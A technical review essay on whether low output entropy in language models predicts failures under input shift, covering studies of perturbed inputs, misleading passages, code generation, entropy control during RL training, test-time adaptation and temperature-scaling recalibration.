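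The probabilities still contained information that the answers had lost. To remove a constant preference for one answer, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score over all items from its score on each item, then took the highest remaining score. On MNLI without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its above-chance performance before the correction and 49% after it. On RTE, the correction cut Qwen3.8-27B's loss of accuracy from 35.7 to 25.3 percentage points. Part of the apparent failure was therefore a shift towards one answer, and a user who saw only the answers would have overestimated how much the models had lost.

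Models can also answer damaged items correctly for poor reasons. With nouns removed, all the systems that answered without first reasoning kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. In MNLI, a negation such as "never" in the hypothesis often indicates a contradiction, so a model can guess the answer without understanding the premise. ANLI has fewer such superficial cues because people wrote its items to fool strong models.

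To check that the models had not simply memorised MNLI, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from recent Wikipedia text. When they deleted the nouns, each of the eight language models kept more of its performance on new items in MNLI's style (50% to 75%) than on new items without the usual cues (37% to 57%). When they deleted everything except nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way kept more of their performance on the items without the usual cues. A model that relies on such a cue may have the same low entropy after an input loses the words a person would need, because the cue is still there.

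*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) removed the correct answer instead of part of the question. The study took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations and replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The five models tested chose this option in only 16% to 38% of cases, and in the rest they nearly always chose a wrong answer.

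Token probabilities signalled uncertainty in some models but not in others. GPT-4o gave its selected option an average probability of 0.88, so its entropy was probably low on most questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.28, barely above the 0.25 expected from an even split between four options. Its entropy must have been close to the maximum, yet its verbalised confidence averaged about 97%. A clinician who read only the verbalised confidence would have missed a strong sign of uncertainty.

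These token probabilities cover only the altered questions, so they can't show whether removing the right answer changed entropy. Because the case descriptions were complete, a model might detect that the right drug was missing from the list and still reject "insufficient information" as a description of the problem.

The same objection applies to another experiment by Tahermazandarani and colleagues, in which they added increasingly strong warnings that clinical details might be missing or ambiguous. GPT-4o's stated confidence fell only from 91% to 90%, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 80%. They interpret the steady confidence as a failure to register uncertainty. But the warnings removed no information from the questions, and the models answered them about as accurately as before, so a large fall in confidence would have been unjustified.

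### Misleading passages

False information can lower entropy. In a small example from *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was. They put different sentences before the question and listed the logits of five possible first tokens. The probabilities and entropies in the table come from applying softmax to those five logits.

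| Sentence before the question | Highest logit | Second-highest logit | Probability of top token | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6 | 25.9 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| A prompt to think about who won in 2024 | 23.3 | 21.0 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| A false claim that "Oliver Trump" won in 2024 | 45.3 | 32.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Without any added sentence, the model answered "Joe Biden", which was out of date but had been correct when the model was trained. Adding the neutral sentence made it less certain, while adding the false sentence made it repeat the invented name with near-total certainty.

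Zhou and colleagues then ran a larger test on three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They took 3,000 questions that came with supporting passages and had another model rewrite the passages to include plausible errors. Each model answered every question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the false one. On questions that a model usually answered correctly by itself but usually got wrong after the false passage, all three models were less uncertain with the false passage than with no passage. The drop in uncertainty was largest in Gemma 3 12B and modest in Fanar, a model designed mainly for Arabic.

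Correct passages also reduced uncertainty on questions where they turned wrong answers into right ones. A user therefore can't tell from a fall in uncertainty whether the passage is true. A passage that states an answer outright makes the reply easy to predict, whether or not that answer is correct. The model may be justifiably certain about what the passage implies and still be wrong about the world. Users who give a model search results or documents risk this error whenever a source is wrong.

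To measure uncertainty in the larger test, Zhou and colleagues added 1 to each of the K highest logits and divided K by the sum. Unlike entropy, this measure falls if every logit rises by 10, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Zhou and colleagues also averaged it over the least uncertain tokens in each reply, which may not be the ones that contain the answer. The example about the president shows that entropy can fall in the same way, but the larger test is only indirect evidence that it usually does.

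### Programs that fail with low entropy

Entropy can be a poor warning of failure even when the input is unchanged. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, studied four programming models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on standard benchmarks that use automated tests to check whether each program works. On two of the benchmarks, entropy separated failing programs from working ones with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.64. None of the 17 uncertainty measures computed from the generated programs reached 0.70 for any model.

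A third benchmark, BigCodeBench, has more complex tasks that use many software libraries. Two of the models had higher average confidence on failing programs than on working ones. CodeLlama's average token confidence was 0.956 on failures and 0.943 on successes. Of its 1,140 programs, 6.5% passed the tests. A random tenth of the programs would include about seven that passed, but the tenth with the lowest entropy included none.

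Averaging probably explains part of the weakness. Most tokens in a program follow from the rules of the language or from names the model has already used, so entropy is low whether or not the logic is correct. In one example, two programs had similar average confidence, but one compared every pair of items in a list and the other compared only neighbouring items. The mistake lies in a few tokens, and after them the rest of the faulty program can be as predictable as a correct one.

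Rathnasuriya and Yang also examined the least confident 10% of tokens in each program to look for short stretches of uncertainty. Confidence in these tokens separated failures from successes slightly better on one benchmark, HumanEval+, but the two groups still overlapped heavily. On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder were more confident even in these tokens when their programs failed than when they succeeded.

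Using entropy to choose which programs to accept gave mixed results. On the benchmark MBPP+, accepting only the quarter of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs with the lowest entropy raised the pass rate from 66% to 79%. The same method barely helped OpenCoder, although OpenCoder was the more accurate model overall. A developer would therefore need to test the method on each model and type of task.

Instruction tuning lowered entropy on failing programs without making entropy a worse predictor of failure. In OpenCoder, the average entropy of failures on MBPP+ fell from 0.48 to 0.24, but the entropy of successes fell by a similar amount, and the AUROC stayed close to 0.5. In DeepSeek-Coder, the entropy of failures also fell, yet the AUROC rose from 0.44 to 0.57. Entropy predicts failure through the difference between failures and successes, so a general fall in entropy doesn't necessarily make it a worse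 predictor.

### Which answers change under small edits

Low entropy might still indicate that an answer will stay the same when the prompt's wording changes, which is a narrower property than correctness. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence of this link in *ProSA*. They asked three chat models common-sense questions, using 12 different prompts for each question. They measured sensitivity as the share of prompt pairs in which one reply was right and the other wrong. If one of the 12 replies is wrong, this happens in 11 of the 66 pairs, a score of 0.17. If six are wrong, it happens in 36 pairs, a score of 0.55.

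All three models were less confident on questions with higher scores. Zhuo and colleagues concluded that sensitivity to prompts essentially reflects the model's confidence. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because a difficult question could cause both low confidence and unstable answers.

The score also treats a question as stable if the model gets it wrong with every prompt. On a set of programming problems, Llama 3 70B had an average accuracy of 71% and a sensitivity score of 0.07, compared with 80% and 0.15 for GPT-4o. Zhuo and colleagues found that Llama tended to fail the hard problems under every prompt, whereas GPT-4o often solved them under some prompts and not others. GPT-4o was less stable partly because it could solve more of the hard problems.

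The French benchmark in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases better. The researchers collected 4,200 multiple-choice questions from seven kinds of task, including reading comprehension, mathematics and judging product reviews. They made two edited versions of each question by omitting apostrophes, removing accents or adding typos from a French keyboard. In the more heavily edited version, omitting apostrophes changed about 5% of the words, while removing accents or adding typos changed about 10%. Two automated reviewers screened all the edits for changes that would affect the answer, and human reviewers checked a sample.

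Six models answered 3,360 of the questions in all three versions. Yu and colleagues recorded the margin of each answer, the probability of the most likely option minus that of the second most likely. They divided each model's originally correct answers into four equal groups by margin. The table shows the results under the heavier edits. Its second and last two columns are percentages of all questions. A confident error is a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence.

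| Model | Right answers that became wrong | Share of these from the lowest-margin quarter | Confident errors, original | Confident errors, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.42% | 86% | 7.74% | 7.95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.68% | 83% | 8.07% | 7.86% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.35% | 94% | 2.80% | 2.47% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.30% | 63% | 24.55% | 23.33% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.45% | 85% | 17.68% | 18.04% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.68% | 87% | 16.64% | 16.88% |

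The quarter with the smallest margins accounted for 63% to 94% of the changes under the heavier edits and 73% to 97% under the lighter ones. If the margin made no difference, it would have accounted for 25%. For Qwen3-8B, the heavier edits turned about 16% of the right answers in that quarter wrong, compared with 0.9% of those in the other three.

When a model chooses between two options, a lower-entropy answer takes a larger shift in the logits to overturn, because the answer changes only if the difference between the two logits passes zero. Under softmax, probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 correspond to a difference of 0.2, and probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 to a difference of 3.9. An edit that moves the difference by 1 against the leading option overturns the first answer but only lowers the probability of the second from 0.98 to 0.95.

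The most certain answers changed least often under these small edits. This is evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis, that low entropy itself makes answers fragile. Yu and colleagues measured margins rather than entropy, but a larger margin always means lower entropy when there are two options, and usually does when there are more. Hiremath and Hiremath designed their score to detect inputs on which a model is both unstable and certain, a combination that was uncommon in the French tests.

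Confidence also responded to the edits roughly as it should. Under the heavier edits, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and average confidence fell by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The temperature that best calibrated each model barely changed. But calibration worsened among some uncertain answers. When Qwen3-14B's confidence was between 40% and 50%, its accuracy was 51% on the original questions but 34% under the heavier edits. Among answers with more than 80% confidence, the relation between confidence and accuracy hardly changed.

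The edits were mild, and the models answered without reasoning first. Larger shifts can have different effects. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models became overconfident in languages absent from their fine-tuning data, and such a change affects far more than the few answers near a tie.

### Unstable answers and confident errors

Low-margin answers account for most of the changes in the French tests, but they don't account for most of the mistakes in every model. Gemma 3 27B got 22.0% of the heavily edited questions wrong. It gave wrong answers with at least 80% confidence to 16.9% of all the questions, so these confident errors made up about 77% of its mistakes. For Qwen3-32B, which was only two percentage points more accurate, the figure was about 12%. If a developer had a person check every answer with less than 80% confidence, about three-quarters of Gemma's errors and an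 eighth of Qwen's would go unchecked. Recalibration could bring many of Gemma's answers below the threshold, including correct ones.

Confident errors were about as common on the original questions as on the edited ones. A warning based on entropy is least able to catch these errors, but an evaluation that measures only the loss of accuracy under shift leaves them out, because the model was already wrong before the edits.

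High entropy over the possible answers is a reasonable sign that the leading answers are nearly tied and that a small edit to the input could change which one the model gives. Low entropy suggests that the answer will stay the same after such an edit, but it may be wrong in every version. Asking the same question in several wordings has the same limitation, since the model can give the same wrong answer each time.

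Rewording the question may not expose an error caused by a misleading passage, because the answer may stay the same as long as the passage remains. Asking the question again without the passage can reveal the conflict if the model originally had the right answer, as it did for many of Zhou and colleagues' questions. A changed answer doesn't show which answer is right, since a passage may also correct outdated information in the model.

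A network's internal activations may contain better evidence of error than its output probabilities. Zhou and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from these activations whether a reply was correct. They tested three models on three sets of questions, and in all nine cases their best classifier had a higher AUROC than the average log-probability of the reply. Scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.83 for the best classifiers and from 0.55 to 0.81 for log-probability. Some of the gains were very small, and choosing the best of several classifiers after the test favours the classifiers. The questions came without misleading passages, so the comparison doesn't show whether the classifiers would detect the confident errors that such passages cause.

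## Whether lower-entropy models fail more on shifted inputs

Within a single model, the most certain answers were the least likely to change under small edits. Models with lower average entropy could still lose more accuracy than other models when inputs shift, because the training that made them more certain may also have changed which answers they prefer. The main theoretical reason to expect larger losses comes from reinforcement learning for control tasks such as robotics, where researchers often reward an agent for varying its choices.

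### Robustness from an entropy bonus

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise expected reward plus a bonus, which is α times the entropy of its actions. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that this makes agents robust to some changes in their rewards and surroundings. In one simulation, they trained agents to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The agent trained without the bonus always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The agent trained with the bonus had learned many routes and often went around it.

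The result about rewards is easy to derive for a single choice among K actions, with α = 1. Let r(a) be the original reward for action a, and π(a) the probability that the agent chooses it. An adversary replaces r with new rewards r̃, subject to the limit

Σ_a exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ K

If the adversary changes nothing, each of the K terms is 1 and the limit is already used up. To lower one reward, the adversary must therefore raise another. Now define q(a) = exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) / K, so that the values of q sum to at most 1. The agent's expected reward after the change is

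Σ_a π(a) r̃(a) = Σ_a π(a) r(a) − Σ_a π(a) log q(a) − log K

The adversary controls only the middle term, −Σ π(a) log q(a). This is a cross-entropy, so its minimum is the entropy H(π), reached when q equals π. The worst case is therefore the expected original reward plus entropy, minus log K. Since log K is constant, maximising this worst case is the same as maximising expected reward plus entropy.

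The table applies the formula to two actions with original rewards of 1 and 0.

| Probability of the better action | Expected original reward | Entropy (nats) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

An agent that always takes the better action can guarantee a reward of only 0.31, because the adversary can cut that action's reward by up to log 2 = 0.69. The policy that applies the softmax function to the rewards has the best guarantee, 0.62. The adversary's most damaging response to this policy is to make both actions' rewards 0.62. Policies with more entropy than this one guarantee less.

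A second theorem covers changes in how the environment responds to the agent's actions, but the agent must train on a more pessimistic version of the reward. In a simulated peg-insertion task, agents with and without the bonus almost always succeeded when the hole moved slightly. When it moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the agent with the bonus still succeeded. Eysenbach and Levine stress that the benefit appears only when α is fairly large.

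Neither theorem covers a change of input. Both hold the agent's action probabilities in each situation fixed and change what follows from its actions. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the text so far. A typo or an unfamiliar subject creates a different situation, in which the network may compute quite different probabilities that the theorems don't constrain. The correct answer usually stays the same.

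Even when the correct answer does change, the guarantee is too weak to help. Swapping the rewards of 1 and 0 makes the adversary's sum e + 1/e = 3.09, which exceeds the limit of 2. The allowed changes also shrink with α, since no reward can fall by more than α log K. Jin and colleagues used an α of 0.001 in one of their runs with an entropy bonus, so for two answers the guarantee covers reward reductions of at most 0.0007.

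### What temperature can and cannot change

Changing the temperature changes a model's output entropy but not which token is most probable. Greedy decoding always picks that token, so low entropy alone can't cause errors when decoding is greedy, which is an argument against the hypothesis.

Entropy does affect accuracy when the model samples its answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.8. One shift in the input lowers this to 0.6, so the right answer is still more likely, and another lowers it to 0.4, so the wrong answer becomes more likely. The table shows the accuracy of sampled answers.

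| Decoding | Original question | Right answer still leads | Wrong answer leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 67% | 55% | 45% |
| Temperature 1 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 94% | 69% | 31% |
| Greedy | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model give its most probable answer more often, which raises accuracy when that answer is right and reduces it when it is wrong. Under either shift, the model loses less accuracy at temperature 2 than at 1 or 0.5, but mainly because it was less accurate before the shift. An evaluation that reports only the loss could rank temperature 2 as the most robust setting, even though its accuracy is the lowest on two of the three questions.

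Entropy also matters if a developer has a model decline to answer whenever its confidence is below a fixed threshold. Lowering the temperature then makes the model give more wrong answers, along with more right ones. The developer could undo this by raising the threshold.

Low entropy during training also affects what a model learns, and this effect is harder to undo. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the replies that the model samples. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) notes that, without entropy control, a model's entropy also limits the size of the gradient. For example, if the model samples a token that had a probability of 0.98, the gradient on that token's logit is proportional to 1 − 0.98 = 0.02. A model that becomes certain too early may therefore stop correcting its mistakes, which would make it less accurate on both familiar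 and unfamiliar inputs.

### Tests outside the training domain

Jin and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on mathematics, then tested it on programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and on following explicit instructions, such as a word limit (IF-Eval). The Spearman rank correlation between entropy and accuracy, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench and +0.63 on IF-Eval, so lower entropy went with better programming but worse instruction following. On the five mathematics benchmarks, the correlation was between −0.15 and 0.42.

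The table shows the out-of-domain results of some of the runs with different entropy controls. The last column is an average over both tests.

| Training | Final entropy (nats) | LiveCodeBench accuracy | IF-Eval accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 3.6% | 22.7% | 55.3% |
| No negative advantages | 0.015 | 10.9% | 28.2% | 52.5% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 12.4% | 29.8% | 52.5% |
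| No clipping | 0.067 | 9.4% | 30.5% | 52.7% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 7.9% | 31.1% | 51.8% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 6.3% | 29.7% | 51.1% |
| Upper limit raised from 20% to 28% | 0.539 | 5.9% | 31.4% | 49.3% |
| No positive advantages | 0.884 | 3.6% | 33.7% | 44.3% |

Ordinary GRPO had the highest average accuracy over the two tests of all 19 trained versions, at 21.1%. The lowest average, 18.0%, came from the adaptive bonus that had kept entropy near its original level. These results count against the idea that low entropy makes models fragile in general, since the runs with the least entropy should then have done worse on both tests. After training on mathematics, every version scored at least as high as the untrained model on both out-of-domain tests.

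Pass@64 doesn't support the hypothesis either. The out-of-domain average fell below the untrained model's in every run, and the three largest falls were in runs that ended with an entropy of 0.33 nats or more. On the mathematics benchmarks, runs that kept more entropy generally had higher pass@64.

Sampling may explain much of the result for programming. Jin and colleagues sampled every reply at a temperature of 1, and a single wrong token can make a program fail. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a fatal mistake, a 300-token program works 74% of the time. At 0.5%, it works 22% of the time. A high-entropy model might therefore score poorly on LiveCodeBench even if its most probable program was usually right. Repeating the tests with greedy decoding would show whether the models had learned different things or differed only in how often sampling introduced a mistake.

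The runs also differed in how they controlled entropy. One method trained at first only on tokens with negative advantages and gradually added the others. It finished with an entropy of 0.33 nats and scored 33.1% on IF-Eval, while the adaptive bonus finished with 0.31 nats and scored 29.7%. This gap in scores is more than half of the range across all the trained versions, so the way a method controls entropy can matter as much as the level it reaches.

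It's also unclear how well a model's entropy in the training domain reflects its entropy in other domains. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that entropy measured on training data carried over well to unseen test sets. Jin and colleagues measured entropy over the text of the prompts and found that training reduced it more on competition mathematics than on IF-Eval. A study of shifted inputs should therefore measure entropy on those inputs too.

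### When entropy falls too early

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that low entropy can do harm. The researchers, at Skywork AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics and programming problems and judged each training run by its average score on AIME24, AIME25 and LiveCodeBench.

With one update per batch of sampled replies, entropy declined gradually and the scores kept improving, reaching 69.2% on AIME24, 53.3% on AIME25 and 50.5% on LiveCodeBench after 2,700 steps. With two or four updates per batch, entropy fell close to zero early in training, and the scores no longer improved consistently and ended lower. This probably wasn't because splitting a batch leaves fewer problems per update, since runs with equally small updates but only one per batch kept their entropy and eventually did better.

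This comparison still can't isolate the effect of entropy, because after the first update the model learns from replies that an earlier version of itself wrote, which could harm learning directly. He and colleagues therefore added an adaptive entropy bonus, with a target of 0.2 nats, to the run with four updates per batch. The bonus prevented the collapse and improved the test scores, although entropy remained unstable. Because the number of updates stayed the same, this result is better evidence that the loss of entropy itself had limited learning.

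However, more entropy did not always improve the scores. In the same four-update setup, raising the upper clipping limit from 20% to 25% or 26.5% slowed the collapse and improved the scores. At 28%, entropy rose sharply and the scores did not improve. In separate experiments with a fixed entropy bonus, a weight of 0.0001 let entropy fall towards zero, while weights from 0.0005 to 0.01 eventually made it rise until the model broke down.

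He and colleagues also varied the temperature at which the model sampled its training replies. At 0.6, entropy was either very low from the start or fell almost to zero within about 100 steps, and learning slowed and then stalled. At 1.0, test accuracy was lower at first but improved more in the end. Changing the temperature can therefore change what a model learns during training, even though it would make no difference to a finished model under greedy decoding.

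He and colleagues describe preventing collapse as a way to improve out-of-distribution performance. Their tests support a narrower claim, because the test problems were new but of the same kind as the training data, which also consisted of mathematics and programming problems. In Jin and colleagues' runs, extra updates per batch also reduced entropy, but without lowering average accuracy in mathematics. Differences in the starting model or the length of training may explain the disagreement, since Skywork's model had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, and the advantage of keeping entropy appeared only after many training steps.

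### Comparing different models

It is easier to compare finished models, but the results are harder to interpret. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) asked models to work out who won an imaginary football shootout from a short commentary. In one version, teams scored by missing the net. In others, the lowest score won, or the players shot a net into a ball. People can solve every version by counting, but a model that follows the usual rules of football will often give the wrong answer.

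Albright and colleagues measured entropy in six models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and averaged the results for each model under each set of rules. Higher average entropy went with lower scores, and wrong answers often had higher entropy than right ones. If low-entropy models were more fragile, one would expect the opposite.

It is weak evidence against the hypothesis, though, because a more capable model is likely to be more certain and more accurate. The scores also include results under the ordinary rules of football, and the analysis did not compare how much accuracy each model lost when the rules changed. Albright and colleagues consider the entropy results inconclusive.

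*Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) shows how the choice of measure can affect such comparisons. The researchers altered 1,000 open-ended questions by misspelling words, swapping them or replacing them with synonyms. They then scored the helpfulness of the replies with a reward model, the kind of network used in RLHF. The table shows the results for the heaviest misspellings, which affected a third of each question.

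| Model | Training | Original score | Score with misspellings | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Pretraining | 22.6 | 15.7 | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | Llama plus supervised fine-tuning | 37.2 | 27.7 | 26% |
| Beaver 7B | Alpaca plus RLHF | 43.2 | 28.4 | 34% |
| Llama 2 7B | Pretraining | 50.2 | 44.6 | 11% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | Llama 2 plus fine-tuning and RLHF | 60.8 | 48.2 | 21% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tends to reduce robustness. In both families, the model with RLHF lost the largest share of its score. But the same reward model still scored its replies to misspelt questions higher than those of its pretrained version. These percentage losses depend on an arbitrary zero point, because reward models are trained only to rank replies. Adding 20 to every score would reduce Llama's loss to 16% and Beaver's to 23%.

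These models probably differed in entropy, since instruction tuning and RLHF usually lower it, but Wang and colleagues did not measure it. Measuring it would not have isolated its effect, because the later models had also been trained on different data and had learned to answer questions in a different style. Any of these differences could have changed how they handled misspellings.

### Training a model to be more certain

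Some experiments avoid part of this problem by lowering entropy on purpose. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward equal to the negative of the average token entropy, whether or not the answer was correct. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training with this reward and with two control rewards, one given only for putting the answer in the right format and the other given at random.

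| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME24 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% |
| Correct format | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% |
| Random | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% |
| Low entropy | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% |

Four of the tests contain mathematics problems, from school level (GSM8K) to competition level, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The entropy reward beat the format reward in 25 of 30 combinations of model and test, so better formatting doesn't explain all of the gain.

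Rewarding certainty can improve sampled answers because a model's most probable answer is usually right more often than a randomly sampled one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on 70% of questions, and on the other 30% gives the right answer 0.2 and a single wrong answer 0.8. Its sampled accuracy is 48%. Training it to be certain of its most probable answer raises that to 70%, which greedy decoding would have achieved without this extra training.

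The results are less informative about new problems. Prabhudesai and colleagues wanted to adapt a model to the questions it has to answer, so they mostly tested models on the same problems they had trained them on, without using the answers in training. They used separate training and test sets only for GSM8K. On that test set, Mistral 7B scored 9.9 points higher with the entropy reward than with the format reward, but the difference was between −0.7 and +1.0 points for the other five models. Several of those models already scored above 85%, which left little room for improvement.

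Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found that the gains from such rewards can be temporary. They trained models on 7,500 MATH problems with three rewards for certainty, including one for low entropy. Most base models improved for about 20 steps and then got worse, some falling below their original accuracy. The table breaks down Qwen2.5-3B's replies to the 500 problems in MATH500.

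| Training steps | Right answers in the correct format | All right answers | Replies in the wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 | 67 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 | 3 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 | 2 |

The early improvement in this model came entirely from formatting. The number of right answers, regardless of format, had fallen slightly by step 20 and then dropped by 28. (The published total for step 40 appears to swap the right and wrong answers, so the table uses the sum of the published categories.) This differs from Prabhudesai and colleagues' comparison with a format reward, but their models were already instruction-tuned, and most of their tests used the training problems.

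Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline in accuracy to overconfidence. They found that words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in reasoning, became less common as entropy fell. But in Qwen2.5-3B, most of this change came before the large drop in right answers. The words fell from 0.7% of the text to 0.4% by step 20, while the number of right answers barely changed, and then only to 0.3% by step 40, during the drop. They also did not compare confidence with accuracy, so their results show that rewarding certainty can eventually make a model less accurate, but not that overconfidence was the reason.

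Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the benefit depends on a model's initial entropy. They mixed the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions, then trained each mixture to lower its output entropy. Models that started with 0.49 to 0.83 nats improved considerably, while those that started with 0.44 or 0.38 nats improved little or not at all. The lower-entropy mixtures also contained more of the instruction-tuned model, so they may have had less room to improve their formatting. Qwen2.5-Math, which had extensive training in mathematics, kept improving throughout, and they suggest that its stronger knowledge explains this.

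### Lowering entropy on shifted inputs

Developers of image classifiers sometimes lower entropy to cope with input shift. In test-time adaptation, the classifier continues to train, without labels, on the new images it receives. Prabhudesai and colleagues explain that one such method, Tent, minimises the entropy of the classifier's predictions, on the assumption that a well-adapted model should be certain about its new inputs. If low entropy made models fragile under shift, Tent should always fail.

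Tent often works well under mild shifts but can fail badly under severe ones. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) found that, in severe cases, some classifiers began to put every image in the same class. *ZeroSiam* (2025) reports that the risk is greater for weaker models, because their uncertain predictions are a less reliable guide for training. Simple arithmetic suggests why sharpening can reduce accuracy. Suppose that, after a shift, a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on 30% of two-option inputs and 0.4 on the rest. Sampling its answers gives 46% accuracy, and making it certain of its preferred answers lowers this to 30%.

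This calculation explains a loss of accuracy but not the collapse to a single class. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical and natural images, traces the collapse to the network's internal representations. A classifier normally represents images of different classes as separate clusters. When the inputs shift, some clusters merge, and the classifier predicts one class too often. Minimising entropy then compresses the merged cluster further, which strengthens the bias until the classifier predicts only one class. *CAMA* (2026) describes a similar process in models that link images with text.

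Both papers prevent the collapse by balancing predictions across classes while still minimising entropy on individual images, so a classifier can be certain about each image and still give varied answers across images. This suggests that the main cause of failure was the bias in its predictions rather than low entropy on each image. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted the nouns, some language models similarly gave nearly the same answer to every damaged item. However, those models were not adapting to their inputs, so the cause may be different.

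*Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) adapts models at test time by minimising perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, on the text of the test inputs, rather than by making their answers more certain. The method is designed for specialist subjects such as medicine and law, and for dialects and slang. Learning to predict the words of a medical question gives the model some information about medical language, whereas becoming more certain of its own answer adds no outside information.

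### What a controlled comparison would need

Most available comparisons don't separate the effect of entropy from other causes. More capable models usually have lower entropy and higher accuracy, which can make low entropy seem to improve robustness. Longer training can create the same impression. In Cui and colleagues' runs, performance rose smoothly as entropy fell, so an early checkpoint would have higher entropy and perform worse.

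The training data can also affect both entropy and accuracy on shifted inputs. Jin and colleagues' run on 616 random problems ended with less entropy than their run on the full set. It was less accurate in mathematics but had a higher average accuracy on the out-of-domain tests, at 20.6% against 19.0%. These runs do not show whether the lower entropy or the smaller set of problems caused either difference.

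A better experiment would train several copies of a model from the same checkpoint, on the same problems and for the same number of steps, varying only how entropy is controlled. Each setting would need several random seeds, because differences of one or two points can arise by chance. The experiment would also need at least two methods of controlling entropy, since methods that reach the same entropy can affect accuracy differently. If entropy itself matters, copies with similar entropy should lose similar amounts of accuracy on shifted inputs, whichever method was used.

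The researchers would then compare copies that were equally accurate on the original problems, because a more accurate copy could lose more points just by starting from a higher score. They would test these copies on rewritten versions of the problems with the same answers and on tasks from other domains. They would report accuracy before and after each shift, along with entropy and calibration on the shifted inputs.

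Each test should use both greedy decoding and sampling. If the low-entropy copies lose more accuracy even under greedy decoding, their training must have changed which answers they rank highest. If they lose more only under sampling, the researchers could adjust the temperatures until the copies have equal entropy and retest. If the difference then disappeared, it would have come from the spread of the probabilities, which developers could change without retraining.

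## Recalibrating a trained model

Developers can correct much of a model's miscalibration after training. A correction can have three separate effects. It can bring confidence closer to accuracy, which lowers ECE. It can make confidence better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, which raises AUROC. It can also make the model right more often on shifted inputs. Only the third effect would make the model less fragile, so a study that reports ECE alone can't show whether recalibration prevents failures.

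### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2017, corrects confidence with a single number. The developer sets aside labelled questions that the model did not train on and records the logits of the possible answers. The developer then finds the temperature T with the lowest NLL on those questions:

min over T of −(1/n) Σ_i log p_T(y_i | x_i)

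Here y_i is the correct answer to question x_i, and p_T(y_i | x_i) is the probability the model assigns to it at temperature T. The developer then divides the model's logits by T for every new question.

Suppose a model gives 98% confidence to every answer on two-option questions but is right only 80% of the time. A confidence of 98% corresponds to a gap of log(0.98/0.02) = 3.89 between the two logits, and 80% to a gap of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. NLL is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, so the best temperature is 3.89/1.39 = 2.8. If a shift in the inputs then cuts accuracy to 60% while the logits stay the same, the best temperature rises to 9.6.

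| Temperature | Confidence | Overconfidence at 80% accuracy | Overconfidence at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 18 points | 38 points |
| 2.8 | 80% | 0 points | 20 points |
| 9.6 | 60% | −20 points | 0 points |

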